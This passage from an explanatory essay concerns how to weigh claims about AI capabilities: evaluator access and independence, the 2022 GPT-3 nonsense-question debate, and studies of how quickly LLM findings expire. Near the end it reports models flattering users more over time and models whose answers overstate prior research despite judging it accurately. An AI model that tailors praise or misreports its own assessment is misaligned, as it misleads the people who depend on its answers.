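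*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Publicly, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording is correct for 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have imagined 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

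Redactions are not always this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies held back nothing else important to its conclusions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views and notice if a company has hired a friendly evaluator. Cotra also thinks that most company claims about loss of control over AI are too vague to verify, so evaluators would do more good by producing new evidence. METR's October assessment fell well short of Cotra's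 standard for transparency, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions. Cotra had allowed for some redactions, but this assessment omits most of its best evidence, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

Evaluators have often lacked access as well as the freedom to publish. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes outside testers working with limited model access, limited information and little time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies with about the same access as the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement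 falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, September 2026) discusses how to make the results of such access useful.

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing and using a model internally. Apollo hopes to do this embedded work itself, but the argument is sound for that kind of danger. To check an announced score, outsiders need the final version, and ordinary access to the released models was enough to expose the gaps for o3 and Llama 4.

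Private benchmarks create a problem because developers want to protect their models while evaluators want to protect their questions, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A company that runs a private test itself sees the questions, which may then end up in its training data. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for closed models easier to trust. If the method works at scale, a company's model could be tested on a benchmark like FrontierMath without anyone having to rely on a verbal promise.

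Working inside a company can also make an evaluator less willing to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar whom Krywko interviewed, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks AI companies not to own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in the forum's longer set of rules. The employment check in those rules misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and no rule can stop an evaluator from worrying about being invited back. These gaps don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding, and METR's blunt remarks about Anthropic's evidence are some evidence that it didn't, at least in those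 reviews.

A company may not fix the problems that evaluators find in its model. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, but a published weakness in one model is still a reason to test the next one for it.

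### Questions to put to the claim

A reader can answer the earlier questions in this list from the announcement itself, while the later ones take more work.

1. Which snapshot did the company test, and can people use it? If the announcement calls it "experimental" or a "preview", the score may not apply to the released model.
2. Did the rival models get the same prompts, number of attempts and computing, and are their scores up to date?
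3. Which benchmarks are missing? The company's previous announcement and its competitors' are good places to look for them.
4. Does the full report contain a less flattering result, such as a harder version of the test? Mythos's 4.4% came from one.
5. Who wrote the test, who paid for it, and could the company see the questions?
6. Would a high or a low score have suited the company here, and did it publish anything that went against its interest?
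7. If the claim is that the model can't do something, how hard did the company try? A better score from an older model is a strong warning.
8. What result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion?
9. Has anyone outside checked the claim? If so, what could they see, who could veto or redact their account, and how much of the evidence did they publish?
10. Would the reader's decision change if the released model did much worse, as o3 did when it scored about 10% instead of 25%? If it would, and the decision can wait, it is better to wait for an outside test.

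## Whether to believe a claim that can no longer be tested

Readers can wait for an outside test of a claim only while the model still runs. In 2022 rictic, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 could tell nonsense questions from sensible ones if someone told it to look out for them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested a less flattering explanation in June 2022. OpenAI has since retired the model, so nobody can settle the matter by asking it more questions, and readers have to decide what to believe from what people wrote at the time.

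### Nonsense, or only unusual?

The LessWrong post replied to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 questions such as when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. GPT-3 gave a date in October 2017. It also said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. Others had noticed the problem earlier. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker asked how many bonks are in a quoit, and GPT-3 answered three.

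In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), rictic told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that had actually happened. Hofstadter did not report telling the model that it could call a question nonsense. A coin flip decided whether each of rictic's questions would be real or nonsensical. The model was text-davinci-002 with default settings. OpenAI later classed it as GPT-3.5, but in 2022 people knew it as GPT-3. According to rictic, the post gave the complete output of a first and only attempt, and GPT-3 had reliably separated Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense from sensible questions.

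Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sensible questions from nonsense. If all the sensible questions in a test are ordinary and all the nonsense is bizarre, both explanations predict the same answers. They predict different answers to odd but meaningful questions, so Davis wrote a set of those.

Davis also saw a flaw in the prompt, because people say things like "yo be real" both to nonsense and to questions that nobody could be expected to answer. The new prompt therefore gave an example of each of three replies: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. Davis published every question tried with this prompt.

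As Davis had predicted, GPT-3 rejected some meaningful questions as nonsense, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" to many easy questions, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it attempted an answer, it got five right and two wrong. Davis judged that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at sorting the three kinds of question, on a very small sample, but was "certainly not reliable".

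The changed prompt makes this a replication with a new setup, so GPT-3 might have done worse because of the new wording. Davis partly addressed this by asking GPT-3 some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt. It again rejected the questions it had previously rejected as nonsense, but gave a wrong answer where it had previously replied "I don't know".

The results don't fully support Davis's explanation either. GPT-3 replied "I don't know" when Davis asked for the name of the prophet Amos's mother, and "yo be real" when Davis asked for the name of his pet lobster. Few people can have asked either question before, but GPT-3 answered them differently, and sensibly. One pair of answers proves little, especially since GPT-3 also replied "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. But a model that reacted only to how strange a question was would probably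 have done worse on the pair.

The report by rictic can be read as making a narrow claim, that GPT-3 with this prompt sorted Hofstadter and Bender's absurd questions from a set of ordinary ones, and a broad claim, that GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense. Davis's test is strong evidence against the broad claim if "could" means "could reliably", but it is little evidence against the narrow one.

### Does evidence expire?

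OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for text-davinci-002 and for davinci, the original GPT-3. In *Old models are already gone :(, it said January 4th!*, a developer complained that they still needed GPT-3 for tests. OpenAI recommended davinci-002 as the replacement for davinci. Despite its name, davinci-002 is a different model from text-davinci-002, so anyone who ran rictic's prompt on it would have been testing the wrong model.

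A sceptic might now dismiss the report altogether:

1. An observation is evidence only if other people can repeat it.
2. Nobody can repeat rictic's test.
3. Therefore rictic's report is not evidence of what GPT-3 could do.

The philosopher Karl Popper is the obvious authority for premise 1. He held that single occurrences that nobody can reproduce have no significance for science, and that scientists shouldn't take even their own observations very seriously until they have repeated them. He had a good reason, since an effect that someone saw once may have been a coincidence, and repetition is the usual way to find out.

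This argument needs a stricter standard for scientific claims than Popper's, however. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* requires that experience be able to refute the claim. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets that standard, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could refute it. By the end of the week nobody can observe that day's weather again, but the forecast was testable, and people who looked out of the window still know whether it was right. The claim about GPT-3 also meets the standard, because GPT-3 could have given another date for the transport of Egypt despite the instruction.

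Even a claim that failed this standard could be true and meaningful. Popper complained that critics kept missing this point. He described falsifiability as dividing meaningful statements into those that can be falsified and those that can't.

The argument also depends on using "can" in two senses. If an observation has to be repeatable at some time, premise 2 is false, because anyone with access to the model could have repeated rictic's test for a year and a half after Davis's. If it has to be repeatable now, rictic's report stopped being evidence on 4 January 2024, although nothing about GPT-3's answers in 2022 had changed. A sceptic who discards rictic's transcript for that reason also has to discard the best evidence against it, Davis's test and Hofstadter's examples, which became unrepeatable on the same day.

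Whole sciences also study events that nobody can rerun. Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, argues that hypotheses about such events can be scientific, against Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, who called hypotheses about the remote past unscientific for that reason. Experimenters typically take one hypothesis and repeat its test under varied conditions. Geologists and palaeontologists instead put forward several rival explanations of a past event, then search for what Cleland calls a smoking gun, a trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others.

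Cleland's main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980, the proposed causes included disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite. Geologists then found large deposits of iridium in the rock layer from the time of the extinction. Iridium is rare at the Earth's surface but common both in meteors and deep inside the Earth, so volcanoes remained a possible cause. Shocked quartz, found later in the same layer, was much harder to explain without an impact, because no known volcanic process could have made so much of it. Geologists still had to establish that the dinosaurs died out quickly around the time of the impact before they could attribute the extinction to it.

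A transcript in which GPT-3 answers ordinary questions and rejects absurd ones is like the iridium, since both explanations fit it. Davis's odd but meaningful questions, like the quartz, distinguish between the explanations, and we can still use them because the answers are on record.

Cleland's reason for optimism applies less well to chatbots. A volcanic eruption leaves far more ash, pumice and lava than anyone needs to infer that it happened, and a criminal has to remove every footprint and fingerprint separately. A session with GPT-3 may leave only one block of pasted text, plus records on OpenAI's servers that outsiders can't see. Text is also much easier to alter than physical evidence such as quartz. The historical method is sound, but someone using it on a retired model may have very little evidence. Even plentiful traces don't help if none of them favors one explanation over another.

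Rerunning an experiment isn't always decisive either. Cleland points out that every test depends on background assumptions, so a prediction may fail because of faulty equipment rather than a false theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, looked for another planet, and found Neptune. Angermeir and colleagues had the same difficulty when they reran published studies on models that may not have been the original versions. Losing the chance to rerun a test still matters, but reruns are only one of several kinds of evidence, and an imperfect one.

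### Testable once or testable never

Outsiders cannot test a claim about text-davinci-002 today, just as they cannot test a company's claim about a model it never releases. But many people used text-davinci-002, and they had a long time to catch a mistake. If nobody contradicted a claim about it, that is slight evidence for the claim. The evidence is only slight because most people who fail to get a result never write about it. For the unreleased model, a lack of contradiction is no evidence at all, because no outsider could have tested the claim.

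In this case people did write about it. One commenter on rictic's post used the same model and instructions, with new questions. GPT-3 correctly rejected a question about the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa. It also wrongly rejected two sensible questions with obscure answers, one about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents and one about the size of the house in which the American writer Lysander Spooner grew up. Another commenter got "yo be real" in reply to a sum with long decimals, and suspected that GPT-3 was confusing nonsense with questions that people rarely ask. Davis, using different questions, gave a very similar explanation.

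A third commenter suspected that the settings were at fault and reran the questions, having GPT-3 write 20 answers to each and return the one to which it assigned the highest probability. GPT-3 now gave a much better answer about the size of Spooner's house, saying that there was no record of it. But when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, it called the question nonsense, although it had earlier answered "No". The commenter concluded that GPT-3 had the ability and that poor sampling had hidden it.

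The answers also varied from one try to the next. At the default settings, the question about Harding's great-grandparents produced "yo be real" on one try and various wrong names on others. The commenter who first asked it later tried a prompt with a "don't know" option, and got "don't know" in one session and "yo be real" in the next. Even a complete transcript therefore shows only one of many different sessions that were possible.

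Answers within a session aren't independent. GPT-3 based each reply on all the preceding text, including its own earlier replies. Once it had rejected one absurd question, it was more likely to reject the next. A commenter pointed out that the reverse could have happened with Hofstadter's list, with each silly answer making another more likely. Ten right answers in one session are therefore weaker evidence than ten right answers in separate sessions.

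An earlier and larger test avoided this problem. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* dates from 2020, before text-davinci-002 existed. It gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of sensible and nonsense questions, then asked each new question separately, at temperature zero. GPT-3 recognised 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It treated 24 of 26 sensible questions as sensible, although its answers to them were sometimes wrong. It also rejected as nonsense five of another ten questions that were sensible but unanswerable, such as one asking for the password to Larry Page's email account.

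Those figures slightly overstate how well GPT-3 did. When it rejected a question about how a hard drive works, the author noticed that every example beginning with "How" was nonsense, added two sensible ones to the prompt, and counted the corrected answer. GPT-3 also seems to have rejected questions partly because they resembled examples it had just seen labelled as nonsense. One of those examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 went on to reject the question why Hawaii has so many rainbows. It rejected six of eight sensible questions written to resemble the nonsense examples. Many of these were neither nonsensical nor unusual, so neither rictic's explanation nor Davis's accounts for the mistakes.

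Hofstadter and the person who ran the 2020 test published their questions and GPT-3's answers, so readers can still check their judgments without access to GPT-3. Hofstadter's list includes a question about the world record for walking across the English Channel. As rictic noted, a Sudanese refugee walked nearly all the way through the tunnel in 2015, so the question isn't pure nonsense, and a model that gave it a serious answer made a smaller mistake than Hofstadter thought. The 2020 test also recorded some of the probabilities behind the answers. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 was right, but not by a comfortable margin. It gave about 36% to "yo", the first word of its correct reply, and 17.5% to the runner-up, which led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks.

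Readers can't tell from a saved transcript whether someone edited it, or what happened in the sessions that people chose not to post. Reports from independent users help with both problems, because several people would have to invent similar transcripts and because their failures appear alongside the successes. Repeating the same report does not help. When Willison passed on rictic's prompt in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* in July 2022, he recorded its wording and date in a second place and brought it to more people who could have tried it, but passing it on was not a second test.

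### Taking someone's word for it

Much of the case still rests on trusting rictic. A defender of the report could argue as follows:

1. People should believe what a witness reports unless they have a particular reason to doubt it.
2. There is no particular reason to doubt rictic.
3. Therefore people should believe that GPT-3 could tell nonsense from sense.

Several philosophers have defended something like premise 1. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Children could hardly learn anything otherwise, since they depend on other people's word long before they can judge who is reliable. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), added that nobody could earn the right to trust others by checking them first. Most people have never seen a baby being born or examined the circulation of the blood, and they would have to rely largely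 on more testimony to check such facts.

John Hardwig extended the point to science in 1985. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or even judged every part of it. If scientists could rely only on what they had checked themselves, nobody would know the result, including the people who produced it.

David Hume took a more demanding view in his 1748 essay on miracles. He also thought that human life depends on testimony, but held that it deserves belief only because experience has shown witnesses to be generally reliable. He concluded that someone who hears an unlikely report should compare how unlikely the event is with how unlikely it is that the witness is lying or mistaken. By this standard, a report of a miracle deserves belief only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous.

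Coady and Hume would disagree about why anyone should believe rictic, but they needn't disagree much about what to believe. Both views support believing that rictic saw the reported replies on a screen. The post gives the model, the prompt and the settings, other people could have exposed a fabrication at once, and GPT-3 had already done something similar in the 2020 test. The reported behavior is also no miracle, since the prompt told the model to write "yo be real" after an absurd question.

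The claim that GPT-3 is "able to reliably distinguish" the two kinds of question is a conclusion from the replies rather than something a witness can observe, so trust in rictic's honesty doesn't extend to it. Hardwig's physicists rely on one another's measurements because their colleagues are trained to make them and would suffer if they made them badly. A pseudonymous author has less to lose, although a regular on a site like LessWrong does have a reputation there. In any case, Davis and the commenters gave specific reasons to doubt the broad claim, so premise 2 is false of it and the argument works only for the narrow claim.

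The burden of proof falls on whoever makes a claim, whichever side of an argument about AI they are on, and it grows with the strength of the claim. A reader who merely declines to accept the claim doesn't have to prove anything. To support the word "reliably", rictic needed a rate over many varied questions. Hofstadter wrote that there were no concepts behind GPT-3's answers. That is a claim about mechanism, and supporting it takes much more than nine or ten silly replies.

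Retiring a model doesn't shift the burden of proof. People who made a strong claim on thin evidence while the model was running can't demand that critics disprove it now, and critics who never tried the model can't count its retirement as a point in their favour. If a company made a flattering claim about its model and then withdrew the model, its financial interest is one more reason to keep requiring evidence from it.

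### Putting numbers on a report

Hume's weighing of two improbabilities can be written as a sum. The rule is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a claim after some new evidence. It needs three figures: how likely the claim was beforehand, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. *All the figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.*

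Take the claim that GPT-3, with rictic's prompt, could separate nonsense from sensible questions in general. Suppose a reader who has seen Hofstadter's examples starts by giving it a probability of 0.30. If it is true, someone who tries the prompt has a 90% chance of getting a session worth reporting. If it is false, that chance is 20%, because a lucky session or an easy set of questions can produce the same impression. After reading the report, the probability is

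(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

One honest report has moved the reader from doubt to moderate belief, mostly because of the gap between 90% and 20%. If the two percentages had been equal, the report would have left the probability at 0.30, however sincere its author was.

Selective reporting narrows that gap. Suppose people mostly post the sessions that worked, so that a false claim would still lead to a report like this one 60% of the time. Then

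(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Four honest people are enough to raise the 20% to about 60%. If each tries the prompt once, with a 20% chance of a misleading success, the chance of at least one such success is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Whoever gets it can truthfully write that it was a first and only attempt, while the others have nothing interesting to post. Strictly, four tries would also raise the 90% to nearly 100%, making the result 0.42 instead of 0.39.

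A reader therefore has to consider not only the author's honesty but also how many other people were trying the same thing, and whether anyone would have heard from them if it hadn't worked. The comments and Davis's test are reassuring in one respect, because disappointing results did get published.

A second report with the same 90% and 20% would raise the probability from 0.66 to about 0.90, but only if it came from a separate test. Willison's recommendation adds no new evidence, so counting it as a second report would wrongly give the same 0.90. Each calculation also has to be about a single claim. Davis's results should lower the probability of the general claim well below 0.66, but they give almost no reason to doubt that GPT-3 rejected the questions that rictic reported.

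### What later models can add

In one comment on rictic's post, a user reported that OpenAI's new ChatGPT could handle all of the questions without the "yo be real" instruction. It is tempting to conclude that this vindicates rictic:

1. Later models can recognise nonsense questions.
2. If a later model can do something, the earlier one could too.
3. Therefore the early report of success was right.

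It is just as tempting to conclude that it refutes Hofstadter:

1. Later models correctly handle the questions that GPT-3 got wrong.
2. If a later model can do something, the earlier one could too, given a fair test.
3. Therefore the early reports of failure were wrong.

Both conclusions depend on the middle premise, which people seldom state. It is plainly false, because it implies that models never improve. If it were true, ChatGPT could do no more than GPT-3, GPT-3 could do no more than GPT-2, and so on back to programs that could barely finish a sentence.

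"Later models can recognise nonsense" is also too vague to be a good premise. Arena, which ranks AI models, tested 88 configurations of models up to GPT-5.4 on 100 nonsense questions phrased in real technical vocabulary. Three models judged whether each answer clearly rejected the question. Rejection rates ran from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48%. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges, which may have raised its score slightly. Newer models have since replaced these, but the spread is wide enough that someone could have "confirmed" or "refuted" either early report by choosing which later model to test.

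Arena's questions are harder than rictic's because they sound plausible and the prompt doesn't warn that some are nonsense. A commenter on rictic's post explained why the warning matters so much. Real people rarely ask nonsense questions, so without a warning, a model might start by giving a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. With a warning, it might start at 1 in 3. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, the model needs evidence from the question that multiplies the odds by 8 if it was warned and by about 40,000 if it wasn't. The commenter's starting figures were guesses, but any reasonable figures would give a large difference. A simple trick, such as noticing that "prime number" and "Obama" seldom occur together, might therefore work on rictic's questions but be useless on Arena's.

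Hofstadter's report of failure and rictic's report of success could therefore both be accurate. GPT-3 answered absurd questions as if they made sense when the prompt contained no warning about them, and rejected the same kind of question when it did. ChatGPT's later behavior could not make either observation false.

A later model's success refutes an old claim only if the claim covered later models. Marcus and Davis (2020), in an article on GPT-3's failures, quoted a passage in which the model began with someone stirring lemonade with a cigarette and drifted to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. No successor can change the fact that GPT-3 wrote that. They also wrote that a problem from a 1972 doctoral thesis, which GPT-3 had failed, remained beyond AI language technology. That claim was about the whole field in August 2020, so a model that solves the problem today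 makes the claim out of date but doesn't show that it was wrong when they made it. If they had written that no language model would ever solve the problem, a single success by any later language model would refute them.

Later models provide some evidence about earlier ones. Suppose a reader has reached a probability of 0.66 for the claim about GPT-3, and somebody then gives a successor the same test. If GPT-3 could do the task, the successor very probably can too, say a 95% chance. If GPT-3 could not, the successor may still have learned to, say a 70% chance. The last column of this table gives the reader's new probability that GPT-3 could do the task. These figures are also illustrative.

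| Result for the later model | Chance if GPT-3 could do it | Chance if GPT-3 could not | 0.66 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 95% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Failure | 5% | 30% | 0.24 |
| Success, after faster progress | 95% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Failure, after faster progress | 5% | 10% | 0.49 |
| Failure, on a poorly matched test | 40% | 50% | 0.61 |

A newer model's success barely changes the reader's estimate, because it was likely either way. The faster models improve, or the more generations separate the two models, the closer the 70% gets to 95%. If it reaches 90%, success raises the probability only from 0.66 to 0.67. So a 2026 model's success in recognising every absurd question on Hofstadter's list is almost no evidence about GPT-3. The list may also have been in the newer model's training data, since *The Economist* published it in 2022.

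Success by a closely related model is stronger evidence that the older model had the ability. OpenAI built ChatGPT from the same GPT-3.5 series as text-davinci-002 and released it only months after Davis's test. A little extra training often changes how a model behaves without adding much to what it can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about GPT-4. If ChatGPT rejected nonsense unprompted, text-davinci-002 quite possibly already had the ability. The evidence would be stronger if somebody had also tried ChatGPT on Davis's odd but meaningful questions, because a model that rejects every strange question would also get full marks on Hofstadter's.

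A successor's failure changes the reader's confidence in the claim much more, lowering it from 0.66 to 0.24. This assumes that models almost never lose an ability, which can be badly wrong. Google's best result on Arena's test fell from 48% with Gemini 3 Pro to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several families of models did worse when they had more room to reason. Arena suggests that training models to reason may teach them to solve whatever problem they receive, making them less inclined to ask whether there is a problem to solve. A successor may also lose an ability because it is smaller and cheaper, or because its developer trained it to be so obliging that it plays along with a silly question.

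Fast progress also makes a successor's failure weaker evidence against the claim. If nine in ten successors would pass whether or not GPT-3 could, one that fails probably has some peculiarity of its own, and the claim's probability falls only to 0.49. A failure is even weaker evidence when the test has changed. GPT-4o-mini's 2% came from technical questions with no warning, whereas GPT-3 had plain questions and an explicit instruction. On the rough figures in the last row of the table, a failure like that should lower the probability from 0.66 to no lower than 0.61.

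## What an old result says about current systems

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models from eight developers. The newer models were released between July 2024 and September 2026 and included large and small, open-weight and closed models. The study is the best direct evidence so far of how often an old result still holds.

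For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same set-up on the newer models and fitted a trend line of the effect against release date. They then divided the line's value on 30 September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. The resulting relative effect is 1 if the effect is as strong as the paper reported and 0 if it is gone. A finding has *expired* if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. For instance, if a paper reported that a misleading hint lowered models' accuracy by 30 points, the finding would expire once the trend line fell to 6 points.

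| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; failing at arithmetic in other number bases; missing facts in the middle of long texts; inventing citations; giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Trouble with questions that require combining two facts; social biases; inventing the names of software packages; giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions |
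| Persisted or strengthened | 8 (16%) and 3 (6%) | Mostly preferences and judgment, such as models that grade answers favouring their own |

Most of the expired findings describe failures at tasks with a right answer. Developers can measure such failures and train models to avoid them, which may be why they fade faster than preferences do. But the topic of a finding is a poor guide to whether it has expired. Six of the 11 findings about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) have expired, including the finding that models give up correct answers. Yet models now adjust their praise to the user's preference more than the original paper reported.

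The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to Губайловский's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Those that expired did so after about 16 months on average. The quickest to expire was the finding that models reason at excessive length about simple arithmetic, which stopped being true six weeks after researchers described it. Two years after publication, about 60% of the effects were still noticeable in new models. The 16-month average leaves out findings that haven't expired, so it is too short as an average for all 50.

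People are already exaggerating these figures as they repeat them. The day after the study appeared, Turner (2026) claimed in the subtitle of a blog post, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, that most claims about language models don't hold up "a few months after publication". Queen and Zou themselves wrote that most had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months. Fewer than half have expired even now.

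The 44% also comes from 50 widely cited findings that Queen and Zou chose. A developer has more reason to fix a famous failure, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", than a little-known one, so obscure failures may well last longer. Even if they had drawn the 50 findings at random, the share for all published findings could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%.

These tests were all run on successors to the original models, so an expired finding may have been true of the model in the original paper. If the trend line shows an effect that is strong in the 2024 models and fades in later ones, the models have probably changed. If the effect is missing from all 20 models, the original finding may have been wrong, or it may have been true only of models older than any in the panel.

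### The invented citations again

Walters and Wilder's finding on invented citations is one of the 50. Queen and Zou sent the original prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invented a citation, though some models still do. A finding can be judged expired from the trend across models while the effect remains strong in individual ones, so a student using a small or old chatbot shouldn't rely on that verdict.

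Queen and Zou took the 55% for GPT-3.5 as the original effect, although Walters and Wilder had also measured 18% for GPT-4. If the relative effect is simply the new rate divided by the old one, this choice changes how to classify the 7% measured for a later ChatGPT on orthopaedic topics. That rate would count as expired against the GPT-3.5 figure, because it is below a fifth of 55% (11%), but only as weakened against the GPT-4 figure, because it is above a fifth of 18% (3.6%). The choice makes little difference for the best current models because, as Turner notes, their rates are at or close to zero.

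An answer that cites real papers can still mislead. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them before. When asked to judge this directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but in its ordinary answers it plainly said so only 8% of the time. The models tended to make open questions sound partly answered and to overstate what related papers had established. All six leading systems had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between what they judged and what they reported. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps.

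Walters and Wilder checked whether each work existed and whether its details were right, so these answers would score well on their test. The claim that chatbots usually invent their sources no longer holds for the best models, but a chatbot's account of the literature may still be wrong.

### How far published tests trail

In April 2026 the journal PLOS One published a paper reporting that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. Turner checked the methods section and found that the AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The journal had received the paper in December 2025, so the tests were done before then. Turner had no complaint about the study's design, and the limitation is noted in the paper's discussion section. But someone who read only the main claim would have thought it was about AI in 2026.

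In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the language models tested in papers were behind the best ones available. From 112,303 papers that matched their search terms, they identified 18,574 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the best model tested with the best model available to the public at the time of the test, using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

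The size of this gap depends heavily on assumed test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they examined state when the tests took place. For the others, they generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead would lower the median to 3.83, and assuming no delay would raise it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that state a date and report tests of a model with a score, the median is 3.52.

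The 3.52 figure rests on better dates, but it may not be typical either. Medical papers give a test date far more often than coding papers, and the gap differs between fields, from about 3 points in scientific reasoning to nearly 13 in education. Gringras and Salahshoor also assumed that papers that named only "ChatGPT" had tested GPT-3.5, which raises the main figure slightly. A rule that takes account of the paper's date lowers that median from 10.45 to 9.01. The gap stays above zero under every assumption they tried. This is good evidence that the typical paper tested a model weaker than the best available, but not that the model was a whole generation behind.

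The gap between the tested model and the best available one is larger for readers than it was for the testers, because models keep improving while a paper awaits publication. The highest score on the index rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period. If the papers with a median gap of 3.52 points took 180 days to appear, the best model would have gained about 6 more points by then, widening the gap to nearly 10.

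Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested, and that the odds of this rise by about 23% with each year of publication. Some of these general conclusions may be justified, since the count includes those drawn from many leading models as well as those drawn from a single weak one. But a doctor or an official who reads only the abstract usually can't tell the two apart.

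The audit doesn't show that half the literature is wrong about AI. As Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They reran none of the tests, so they can't say whether any paper's conclusion would change with a better model. They also don't know why researchers chose the models they did, though cost, access and slow publication are plausible reasons. They did check whether papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference.

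*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model tested in each was a median of 281 days old when the work appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model had been superseded by the time the work appeared, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

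Iacono picked the 40 works for variety, with help from an AI model, and coded them alone, so the figures describe only those works and can't be extended to the whole field. They do show that quick publication by a journal isn't always enough to keep a paper current. One paper came out three days after the journal accepted it, but the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old. Preprints aren't always current either. In three posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were at least 455 days old.

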